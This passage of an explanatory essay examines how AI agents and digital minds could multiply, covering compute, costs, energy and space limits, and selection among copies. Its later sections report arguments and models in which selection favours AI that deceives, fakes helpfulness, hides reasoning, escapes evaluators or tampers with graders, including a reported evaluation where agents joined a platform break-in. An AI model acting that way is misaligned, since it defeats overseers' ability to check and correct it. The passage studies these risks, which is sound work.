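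A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post asked whether it would be slavery to employ someone who wanted nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. The commenter thought not, but was less sure that deliberately creating such a person would be right. If AI companies can choose what their systems want, they can make servants who never object, so a lack of complaints would be little evidence that the arrangement is fair.

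Hanson and Bostrom both expect competition to replace present human values with whatever multiplies best. Bostrom sees this as a reason to control competition. Hanson thinks present culture is failing anyway and its successors have a better chance if nobody holds them back. He gives no strong evidence that humans would do well in such a world, and finds it "inexplicable" that some people expect digital minds to exterminate humans.

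### The law at the end of 2026

The best-known AI laws regulate powerful models without limiting how many copies a company may run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Officials can also consider the number of users. A developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, but can then run as many instances as it has servers for. The act does not mention digital minds. In 2025 Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international organization with a plan for them.

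The export controls on AI chips that the United States introduced in 2022 are closer to a limit on copies, because they restrict how much advanced hardware some countries can buy. But they are meant to preserve a military and technological lead, and they don't limit how many copies companies in the United States can run.

It is unclear whether any law or bill at the end of 2026 caps the number of copies, since a national or state legislature could have taken up the idea without attracting much attention. Any cap would require a legal definition of a copy. One program can serve a hundred customers at once, and a company could replace ten agents with one faster agent that does the same work.

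## How fast and how far copies could multiply

In September 2026, about 10,000 copies of an unreleased OpenAI model worked together to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. After 88 hours they had a proof that a smooth flow can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (words or parts of words).

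Two conversion rates from the research organisation Epoch AI give a rough idea of how much human work that is. The first, from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, the agents did about 2,200 years of full-time thinking. The second is based on software tasks that take a person an hour, for which the model GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens. That gives 65 to 650 years of work. Neither rate comes from research mathematics, so the true figure could lie well outside both estimates.

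### What an agent costs

OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If that means $2 million to $9 million, and all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, each agent cost about $2 to $10 an hour. At that rate, an agent would cost $4,500 to $20,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours, or $20,000 to $90,000 for a year of running nonstop. If fewer agents ran in the early stages, the hourly cost per agent was higher.

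In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10 a debugging task that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. A 2,000-hour working year of such tasks would cost $2,000 to $20,000 with the model and $100,000 to $200,000 with the engineer. The $15,000 annual cost of a copy in the contract-lawyer example is within the model's range, but that copy could do all of a lawyer's tasks, while GPT-5 could do only some of an engineer's.

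### How many copies the chips could run

The number of agents that a stock of hardware can run is

N = Q/q

where *Q* is the compute available for running agents and *q* is the compute that one agent needs. *Counting AGIs*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, uses this formula to estimate the first population of human-level AI systems. *Q* is fairly easy to estimate from chip sales, but *q* is not.

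Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had enough hardware to perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day for its users, or 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> a second. If a digital worker needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a common guess for the human brain, *N* is about 116,000. With Restrepo's middle figure for the brain, *N* is about 1,200. Counting tokens gives much larger numbers. OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 80 million people at the speed of human thought, or between 2.4 million and 24 million at the rate for software tasks. Epoch AI settled on 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The token counts are the better guide because they measure what present models use rather than what a brain might use, but they apply only to tasks the models can do.

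A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents the whole industry could run. Li and Bye calculated how many AI chips manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, since this component currently limits chip production. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They arrived at 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

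The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, or roughly one for every person alive.

These are maximums, since developers also need chips to train new models. In 2025 OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its chips to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the lower revenue corresponds to the lower number of agents, customers would pay about $40,000 to $90,000 for an agent to work as many hours as an employee does in a year. That is several times what the Navier–Stokes agents seem to have cost OpenAI. Li and Bye are not sure customers will want so many agents at that price, so there could be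 a glut.

### How fast the number is growing

*N* grows with the number of chips and with better software that lets each agent do the same work with less compute. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, because agents also depend on memory and the links between chips, which improved faster than raw speed.

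Estimates of software progress are less certain. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper by MIT researchers, puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. A company with a fixed budget could therefore run several times as many agents of a given ability each year as the year before. But prices also fall because hardware gets cheaper and sellers compete, so multiplying these rates by the growth in chips would count some progress twice. After removing both effects, the paper estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year.

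| | Number multiplies each year by | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, same software | 2.6 | 9 months |
| More chips and better software | 7.8 | 4 months |
| The same, counting capacity for agents | 13.8 | 3 months |
| Fastest sustained human growth | 1.04 | 18 years |

The highest recorded human population growth rate, about 4 per cent a year, belongs to groups such as the Hutterites, a communal Protestant people in North America whose families averaged about ten children in the first half of the twentieth century. Such a population doubles in about 18 years. Copies that doubled every four months would double 54 times in that period, turning a hundred million agents into more than 10<sup>24</sup>, which no chip industry on Earth could support. The present pace must therefore slow within a few decades at most.

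### What slows it

Growth in AI computing power has already slowed somewhat. The computing power that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. An earlier estimate by Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. New factories take years to build, and few companies can make the most advanced memory and processors.

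For now, chips appear to be scarcer than work for them to do. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Shiller expected people's interest in digital minds to run out before compute did. But his forecast covers minds with personalities and goals, while most of today's demand is for software that writes code or answers questions.

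Money could run short too. Epoch AI put investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 per cent. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 90 per cent after six years. Long before then, further growth in compute would depend on cheaper chips or a very fast-growing economy. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says that present trends in compute could continue until 2030, but that nervous investors, strict regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could end them earlier.

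Better software doesn't always lead to more copies, because developers can use the freed computing power to run larger models or let each agent think for longer. If agents become three times as efficient but users have each one do three times as much work per answer, the number of agents grows only as fast as the hardware. On Li and Bye's figures, the chips that run one agent on a leading model could run between 11 and 58 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but customers often prefer the better model. One very good mathematician may be worth more than fifty mediocre ones, and the same is probably true of agents.

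Agents also still need people for some tasks, the weak links in Jones's account of growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on the organisation's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the best models available, but none met the standard for an employee. Automation of physical work is further behind. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, compared with millions of agents on servers. But production was doubling every six months, and at that pace annual production would pass a billion robots in eight years.

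Each additional copy on a single project also contributes less. In work that Epoch AI published in July 2026, economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could progress slowly if nobody knew how to divide their work and combine the results. OpenAI's project shows both this difficulty and a way around it. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, or some 5,000 agent-hours, while the Navier–Stokes group used up to 880,000. The agents in that group could talk to each other, but OpenAI's researchers also collected useful ideas from separate groups and shared them.

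Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that one fault can stop thousands of copies of a model at once, because they share the same weights and often the same machines. A human workforce has no equivalent weakness, except perhaps in an epidemic.

Agents might be able to weaken some of these obstacles themselves. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests that digital people could design chips, direct mining robots and run factories. This work would increase the supply of the computers they run on. How fast that supply could grow depends on how quickly an automated economy could duplicate its mines, power stations and chip factories, and no one has good evidence about this.

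### Twenty doublings on Earth

Factories need energy, however quickly they can copy themselves. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so 100 gigawatts, or 10<sup>11</sup> watts, is a convenient starting point for the next few years. About 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight reach the Earth, which is a million times as much. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million, AI could double its power use only 20 times before it needed all the sunlight.

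The table shows how long this would take at two speeds. One is a doubling every ten months, which is how fast the record power capacity of a single data centre has grown since mid-2024.

| Power supply | Watts | Doublings from 10<sup>11</sup> | Doubling every 10 months | Growing 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity today | 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 5 | 4 years | 90 years |
| All human energy use today | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 8 | 6 years | 135 years |
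| Sunlight reaching Earth | 10<sup>17</sup> | 20 | 17 years | 350 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 52 | 43 years | 920 years |

Even the times in the slower column are short compared with the history of farming. Both columns ignore practical problems, such as how to feed people if solar panels covered every field. Nuclear fusion could supply power without sunlight, but all the energy it produced would end up as heat. If computers gave off as much heat as the planet receives from the Sun, it would be far too hot for people, and probably for the computers.

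More efficient computers could run more minds on the same energy. Suppose an agent needs one kilowatt, including cooling. Then 10<sup>11</sup> watts can run 100 million agents and 10<sup>17</sup> watts can run 100 trillion. If engineers cut the power per agent to a thousandth, 10<sup>17</sup> watts could run 100 quadrillion agents, which is about ten more doublings.

Energy efficiency can't keep improving forever either. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The best AI chips of 2026 use around 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for a simple operation, so even if each operation erased only one bit, efficiency could double about 25 more times before reaching that limit. Cleverer programs could do the same thinking with fewer operations, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy per operation,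 but they would have to run slowly.

### The cube of time

Leaving the Earth postpones the limit. The Sun gives off about four billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, which allows 32 more doublings. After that, a civilization needs other stars, and it can't travel to them faster than light.

Suppose settlers spread in every direction at speed *v*. After *t* years they have reached a sphere with a volume of

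V = (4/3)π(vt)<sup>3</sup>

If stars are spread evenly, the energy and matter available grow with this volume. Dividing the growth of the volume by the volume itself gives a growth rate of

(dV/dt)/V = 3/t

Faster ships give a civilization more stars at any given date but don't raise the percentage rate at which its territory grows. That rate is 3/*t* a year, where *t* is the number of years since expansion began, or 3 per cent after a century, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand. Our part of the galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so once settlers had reached its upper and lower edges they could spread only sideways, and the rate would fall to about 2/*t*.

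Exponential growth soon overtakes even expansion at the speed of light. A population that started by using all the energy of one star and spread at that speed could reach some 17 million stars in a thousand years, assuming the density of stars near the Sun, about 0.004 per cubic light year.

| Population growth per year | Stars needed after 1,000 years | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 20 | 17 million |
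| 1% | 21,000 | 17 million |
| 2% | 400 million | 17 million |
| 4% | 10<sup>17</sup> | 17 million |

At 1 per cent annual growth, the population still has plenty of room after a thousand years of expansion, but it runs out before year 1,900. A lower rate only delays this. No expansion can therefore support exponential copying indefinitely, unless minds keep needing less energy. A civilization could keep adding copies by running all of them more slowly, but the total amount of thinking would grow no faster than before.

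Fast copying supports the Malthusian view in one respect. Humans in rich countries would need centuries to fill a new world, if they filled it at all. Copies that can double in months would use up the resources of each new star almost as soon as they reached it, then stop growing in number until they reached the next. If only resources limit copying, most minds in a long-lived civilization would live near subsistence, regardless of how fast growth was at the start.

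### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

Premise 4 of the argument from affluence is that civilizations expand because growing populations need more room. For digital minds, the scarce resources would be energy and raw materials. Cold Takes imagines a digital population growing until it has to leave the solar system to find enough of both for more computers. Settlement would also be easier than for humans, because digital people need no air, food or farmland and could live wherever a computer can run.

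Emulations would need very little space. Hanson calculated, from speculative designs for tiny mechanical computers, that an emulation running about 260 times as fast as a human could have a body only 7 millimetres tall and a brain that used about 16 watts. Billions of emulations this size could live comfortably in one high-rise building. A billion of them would use 16 gigawatts, about as much as 16 of the largest data centres of 2026, so cooling would become a problem long before floor space did.

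Distances feel greater to a mind that runs faster. A trip at the speed of light to the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, would feel like about 1,100 years to a mind running 260 times as fast as a human's. A radio message to Mars and back takes at least six minutes, which would feel to that mind like more than a day. Hanson therefore expected fast emulations to find space colonization slower and more forbidding than humans do, other things being equal.

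A crew of digital minds can make a long interstellar journey feel short by switching itself off or running slowly. Those who stay behind can't avoid the wait so easily if they want anything back, such as goods, news or a friend's company. Long delays are therefore a better argument against an interstellar trading empire than against settlement by people who don't plan to return.

Interest rates may be a stronger reason to stay, at least at first. To a fast mind, an interest rate of 5 per cent a year looks tiny, so investments with distant rewards seem less attractive. Hanson added that if fast minds also made the economy grow faster, interest rates should rise to match. If the economy doubled every month, as in *The Age of Em*, money invested at home would double 50 times while a ship travelled to the nearest star at the speed of light. The voyage would have to return about a million billion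 times its cost to break even, so nobody would fund it as an investment. But growth that fast soon reaches the limits of the solar system. Returns at home then fall, and other stars begin to look attractive.

A civilization of digital minds might grow enormously for decades or centuries without leaving home, so an absence of visible starships wouldn't show that it had stopped growing. The heat from its computers might be easier to detect than starships.

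### Settlement by a few

With machines that copy themselves, a civilization could spread to other stars without moving outward together or waiting until most of its members want to, as the argument has assumed so far. A single probe could travel to another star, build a factory from local rock and launch two more. If every probe did the same, 37 generations would be enough for more than 100 billion colonies, roughly the number of stars in the galaxy. The galaxy's size would still limit how fast they could spread, since a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light needs a million years to cross it. But the expansion would require only one decision, to launch the first probe, and could continue even if the home population shrank to the size of a village.

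Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out a much larger version in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). Robots would take apart the planet Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the construction of the next, so the job would take only decades. The swarm could then launch self-copying probes towards other galaxies, using about six hours of the Sun's output. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach over 100 million galaxies, and those travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion. The plan needs good automation and a lot of energy, but not many people.

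In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that colonists at the frontier of such an expansion fall behind if they settle down to enjoy a new system instead of spending its resources on launching more ships. After many generations, the leading colonists descend from those who launched soonest, even if their tastes were unusual at home. The frontier's speed doesn't depend on how content everyone else is to stay where they are.

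The technology is the weakest part of these arguments. Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock, let alone one that still works after a thousand years in space. Computer chips depend on thousands of specialized suppliers, and a probe would have to carry the means to replace them all. Armstrong and Sandberg's project would also be hard to keep secret, because other people would see a planet being taken apart and have decades to object. A small group might send one modest probe, but only if nobody more powerful wanted to stop it.

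Still, low fertility is a weaker explanation for a quiet galaxy if probes can copy themselves. In Gros's model, the galaxy stays quiet because civilizations lose interest in expansion. With self-copying probes, it isn't enough for most members of a civilization to lose interest. Every group able to launch a probe must decide against it or be stopped, for as long as the civilization lasts. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes from millions of other galaxies could have reached ours by now. Civilizations in all of those galaxies would have had to refrain from launching probes, and it is easier to believe that few or none of the galaxies ever produced a civilization able to launch them.

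## Whether selection favours minds that copy themselves

The argument from affluence depends on people's wishes staying roughly as they are. But if most people want small families and a few want large ones, the children of the few make up a growing share of each generation. Average fertility can then recover without anyone changing their mind. This is selection, in which some types multiply faster than others and pass their traits on. Among copyable minds, selection could favour those most willing to make copies, and it could work much faster than among humans.

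### Large families

Hanson described the human case in 1994, citing *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. If children inherit their parents' values, a species should eventually hold the values that produce the largest population its technology can sustain. On this view, Europe's declining populations are a temporary result of sudden changes in how people live. Hanson gave the Hutterites, with their very large families, as an example of a minority that might take over.

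About 50,000 Hutterites are alive today, or one person in 160,000. If their number doubled every 18 years and the rest of the population stayed constant, they would make up half of humanity in about 310 years. But Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s, long before their tradition of having many children could spread that far.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, applied the idea to population forecasts. The UN assumes that fertility in rich countries tends towards a long-term average. Collins and Page instead let fertility rise as children from larger families, who partly share their parents' tendency to have more children, become a larger share of the population. Their model uses the breeder's equation, which Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* explains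 for general readers:

R = h<sup>2</sup> × S

*R* is the change in a trait from one generation to the next. *S* is how far parents exceed the average, counting each parent once per child, and *h*<sup>2</sup>, the heritability, is the fraction of that difference their children inherit.

Suppose women have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. The average child then comes from a family of 2.5 children, because large families contribute more children, so the selection differential *S* is 1. With a heritability of 0.2, fertility rises by 0.2 per generation and reaches 2.1 after three generations, or about 90 years. With a heritability of 0.05, reaching 2.1 takes 12 generations. Heritability estimates from twins vary widely between countries and periods, so neither value is reliable.

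Culture can also change fertility much faster than selection does. The world fertility rate has fallen by almost three births per woman since the 1960s, while selection in the first example would have added about 0.4. Hanson answers that people differ in how readily they adopt values from outside the family. If this trait is also inherited, the least receptive people should become more common, which is consistent with the insular habits of the Hutterites. But this would take many generations, and Hanson was more cautious in Overcoming Bias' *Future Fertility*, where he argued that people can't foresee humanity's future fertility from their own present wishes.

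### Twenty doublings

Let *x* be the share of a population that belongs to some type, *x*<sub>0</sub> its share at the start, *g* the type's growth rate and *g*<sub>0</sub> the growth rate of everyone else. After a time *t*,

x/(1 − x) = x<sub>0</sub>/(1 − x<sub>0</sub>) × e<sup>(g − g<sub>0</sub>)t</sup>

Selection depends only on the difference between the types' growth rates. Suppose one mind in a million belongs to a type that doubles every month, while the number of other minds stays constant. After 20 months the type has multiplied by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, and is about as numerous as all the others combined. After 27 months it makes up more than 99 per cent of the population.

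| Growth of a one-in-a-million type, compared with the rest | Time to reach half the population |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 years | 360 years |
| Doubles every year | 20 years |
| Doubles every month | 20 months |
| Grows 1% a month faster | About 116 years |

The last row shows that selection among copies need not be quick, because if every type doubles monthly, their shares don't change.

Copying makes large differences in reproduction possible, since one mind may refuse to make any copies while another makes a thousand. It also makes inheritance far more reliable. A child inherits half of each parent's genes and then picks up ideas from friends and teachers, but a copy of a forty-year-old starts with all of that person's values, so heritability in the breeder's equation is close to 1.

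### Which emulations would multiply

Hanson doubts that a values limit, where hardly any capable mind wants another copy at the going wage, would keep emulations' pay above subsistence for long. Minds that refuse low wages leave few copies, so he thinks most emulations would soon share the values of the few originals who accepted the least pay for a given amount of work. He therefore thinks a poll of possible emulations would be misleading. It would probably find few willing to work for a subsistence income, since few people today would choose to.

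Lenders would speed up this selection. An investor who wants to finance copies has a reason to look for capable people with extreme or pliable values, since they are the most likely to repay the loan. In ordinary evolution, such people become more common only by leaving more descendants, but an investor can pick them out at the start.

Hanson, however, expects selection to favour the lineage that earns the highest long-run return on its wealth, not the one keenest to copy itself. He counts new copies, new skills and useful leisure as investments. In an invented example, three lineages start with $1 million each, and a copy's hardware costs $30,000. The reluctant lineage puts a tenth of its wealth into hardware and lives comfortably. The careful one puts in 60 per cent and keeps the rest for training and reserves. The reckless one spends everything on hardware, and many of its copies can't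 find enough work to pay their bills.

| Lineage | Yearly change in wealth | Copies at the start | Wealth after 20 years | Copies after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | +5% | 3 | $2.7 million | 9 |
| Careful | +20% | 20 | $38 million | 767 |
| Reckless | −10% | 33 | $120,000 | 4 |

The reckless lineage has the most copies for less than two years. For the same reason, Hanson doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible. They would keep any rest, company or pleasant surroundings that made them productive enough to cover the cost, and gradually lose luxuries that didn't.

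The wish for children would probably become less common among emulations, although Hanson thought it might be the hardest human value to change. An emulated child would be a poor investment because adult copies could supply new perspectives more cheaply. Selection among emulations could therefore work against a desire that high-fertility human groups pass on.

A lineage must also survive bad luck, so selection should favour minds that are bold about risks their copies face separately and cautious about risks they share. Suppose a gamble triples a copy's wealth half the time and otherwise destroys 90 per cent of it. If a million copies gamble separately, the lineage's total wealth grows by about 55 per cent each round. If one event decides the result for them all, a win and a loss leave the lineage with 30 per cent of what it had.

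Hanson's argument is fairly strong for emulations that control their own copying and compete freely, since people already differ greatly in how much hardship they will accept. It is weaker on how far selection would change values. Once copies of the original most willing to accept hardship fill a profession, selection cannot push values further until some copies' values drift with age or experience. Hanson expected that drift to determine how fast values changed from then on.

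### Developers and buyers as selectors

A company decides how many instances of an AI model to run, and customers influence the number by what they pay for. Selection can act on AI models even if they have no desires, as long as they meet three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

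Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in how widely variants spread. Companies give agents different goals and constraints. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, or imitate a rival's product. Some models also attract far more use than others. A human generation lasts decades, but Hendrycks thought AI systems able to edit their own code could eventually produce many generations within minutes.

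Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI agents that tend to deceive people, gain power and protect themselves. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes make more money. Their owner can then afford more of them, and other companies copy the design. After a year without obvious mistakes, managers stop checking the agents' work because checking costs money.

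Lewontin's conditions seem to hold, but they don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, for any behaviour that spreads an AI system at others' expense. By that definition, an honest and obedient bookkeeping program could be selfish if it did the job so well that a person lost theirs. In one of his examples, Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because people found it faster and more reliable. That competition favoured usefulness, along with any other traits users didn't notice or mind.

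In a market where companies start every instance, a model that wants to be copied gets no more copies than an equally useful model that is indifferent. Wanting copies helps only if it leads the model to work harder, appear more useful than it is, or start instances without permission.

Developers can also retrain models between releases. Suppose 10 per cent of all instances run models that bend rules, and that use of these models grows by 20 per cent per release while use of the others stays level. Selection raises their share to 11.8 per cent in one release. If developers remove the trait from more than about 15 per cent of those instances, the share falls. A trait that developers dislike can therefore spread only if they often fail to find it, can't remove it or decide to keep it because it is profitable.

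In April 2026 the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels gave a more conditional warning in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where AI systems reproduce in an open environment and the survivors spread. Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, was a small ecosystem of this kind. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and parasites soon evolved among them.

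Müller and colleagues think AI research is becoming more like an ecosystem. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. The philosopher Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the machine's designers chose the tests, two sets of programming problems, so this is still breeding rather than natural selection. He is right about that system, though a system that ran on its own earnings would be harder to classify. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until somebody defines measurable thresholds for it.

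### Helpfulness as insurance

Helping people uses resources that an AI lineage could use to make more copies of itself. In November 2026 Lo and Zhao, both at MIT, published a mathematical model of when selection would still favour helping. In the model, an "aligned" instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on replication. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year.

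If helpful AI makes all of humanity richer, every AI lineage benefits, including those that did nothing. Helpful lineages gain an advantage only if people treat them better than their competitors, and in the model this matters most after a disaster. One fault can stop every instance of a lineage at once, and helpfulness protects a lineage against this if people restore the instances that helped them and leave the rest switched off.

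Suppose every instance becomes two in a normal cycle, helping reduces that growth by 10 per cent, and an instance survives a failure only if it was aligned. The table shows how much a lineage grows over 19 normal cycles and one failure.

| Share of instances that are aligned | Growth in a normal cycle | What a failure leaves | Size after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | Nothing | 0 |
| 10% | × 1.98 | 10% | 43,000 times the start |
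| 50% | × 1.9 | 50% | 99,000 times the start |
| All | × 1.8 | 100% | 71,000 times the start |

The half-aligned lineage does best, but this result depends on failures being shared across instances. If each instance had a separate 5 per cent chance of failing per cycle, a large self-directed lineage would grow 1.9-fold per cycle and an aligned one only 1.76-fold, so selection would favour giving no help at all.

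In general, let *p* be the chance of a shared failure per cycle. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *q* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what human help provides. If *s* is above one half, selection favours an aligned share of

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + q)/(2s − 1)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second grows when people restore the wrong instances or when a lineage can repair itself, since both provide protection without the cost of helping.

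With a 2 per cent chance of failure per cycle and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the results are:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair compared with human help | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | None | 0 |
| 100% | 25% | 0 |

Selection favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy exceeds

s<sub>min</sub> = [(1 − p)c(1 + q) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

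and self-repair stays below

q<sub>max</sub> = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In this example, people must choose correctly more than 85.5 per cent of the time even if the lineage can't repair itself at all. If they never make mistakes, alignment still disappears once self-repair reaches about 20 per cent of human help.

Regular rewards are a much stronger incentive. Suppose people also reward helpful behaviour in normal cycles, with the same accuracy, by giving an instance a fraction *B* of its usual growth. Selection favours full alignment if

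(2s − 1)B ≥ c

At 95 per cent accuracy, a reward of just over 11 per cent offsets the 10 per cent loss from helping. Commercial AI probably resembles this case more than the insurance case, because customers pay every month and disasters are rare. But customers reward behaviour that helps them, or seems to, and that behaviour may harm other people.

### How helpfulness could erode

Lo and Zhao then ask whether these conditions would last, since a lineage could invest in repairing itself instead of helping people. If accuracy is 95 per cent, helping has a 10 per cent cost and humans give enough help to replace a lost instance, selection favours helping as long as each unit of resources spent on self-repair yields fewer than nine units of recovery. Above nine, selection switches abruptly to favouring self-reliance.

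Growth in the number of instances can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances after each failure, doubling the number of instances halves the help each one gets. In the example with perfect targeting, a lineage whose self-repair starts at 6 per cent of human help passes the 20 per cent limit after doubling twice. The loss is permanent if the lineage can keep growing without humans.

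People might also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking burdens the person who does it, while everyone shares much of the benefit. In the model, careful people then have fewer descendants, and careful habits die out unless enough people already have them and gain some private benefit from them. This is one of the less convincing parts, because companies and governments can pay for evaluation without waiting for careful habits to evolve.

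Harsher penalties don't always favour honest help. Suppose evaluators cut the replication of instances they judge self-directed, but get 10 per cent of judgements wrong. Helping reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent, faking help by 15 per cent and escaping the evaluators by 20 per cent. Honestly helpful instances then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Self-directed instances grow faster if the penalty is lower, while a higher one slows helpful instances so much through mistaken judgements that those faking help grow faster.

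Lo and Zhao cite two examples of evasion. When developers penalized misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning, models learned to hide it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, many of about 1,200 agents tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. These cases show that present models can evade control, but not that evasion has increased the number of copies of any model.

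If people remove the penalties and stop favouring helpful systems, and alignment reduces growth by 5 per cent per cycle, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value over 50 cycles, roughly one human generation. Other changes are much slower. A favoured type that starts at one in a million and grows 1 per cent faster per cycle needs at least 1,380 cycles on average to catch up, or about 345 years at three months per cycle. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the typical population took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to come close to the mix that selection favoured.

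Partial alignment may also be too little to protect people. If a self-directed instance harms humanity half as much as an aligned one helps, at least a third of instances must be aligned for humans to do well as AI becomes very numerous. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of assumed values and found enough alignment in 2.4 per cent of them. A normal reward of 20 per cent raised this to 36.4 per cent. These percentages depend on the values they chose, so they are not probabilities of survival. In the model, however, AI that can't repair itself shrinks before it can drive the human population to zero, because the help available after failures declines with the number of humans.

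All of this is theory, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as conditions rather than forecasts. The favourable result requires people to recognize helpful systems and control whether those systems recover. Today, when a company's data centre fails, the company restores its model because the model earns money, whether or not the model has helped anyone else.

The result also requires instances of one lineage to act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies with the same weights often behave alike. If they all make the same choice in each cycle, selection favours full alignment or none. With perfect targeting, alignment can then survive only if self-repair is at most about 0.6 per cent of human help, down from 20 per cent. Lo and Zhao treat identical choices as an extreme case, but copies of one model may be closer to that than to full independence.

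### Exact copies

Identical copies of one frozen model are all equally willing to copy themselves, so selection can't make that trait more common among them. Copying can therefore make selection fast at first and then halt it, because the best existing type spreads but no better one appears.

Variation can still arise because companies train competing models, customers adapt them, and agents accumulate notes and instructions that differ between instances. New instances can inherit an agent's notes even if the weights never change. Developers also deliberately improve AI, so its evolution doesn't depend on chance mutations. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that AI could evolve faster than organisms partly because it can pass on what it has learned.

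### Breeding for docility

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) by comparing AI to domestic animals. Farmers choose which animals reproduce and have bred many to be calm and obedient. AI companies similarly compete to sell systems that do as customers ask. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, but they don't think market competition amounts to unsupervised reproduction.

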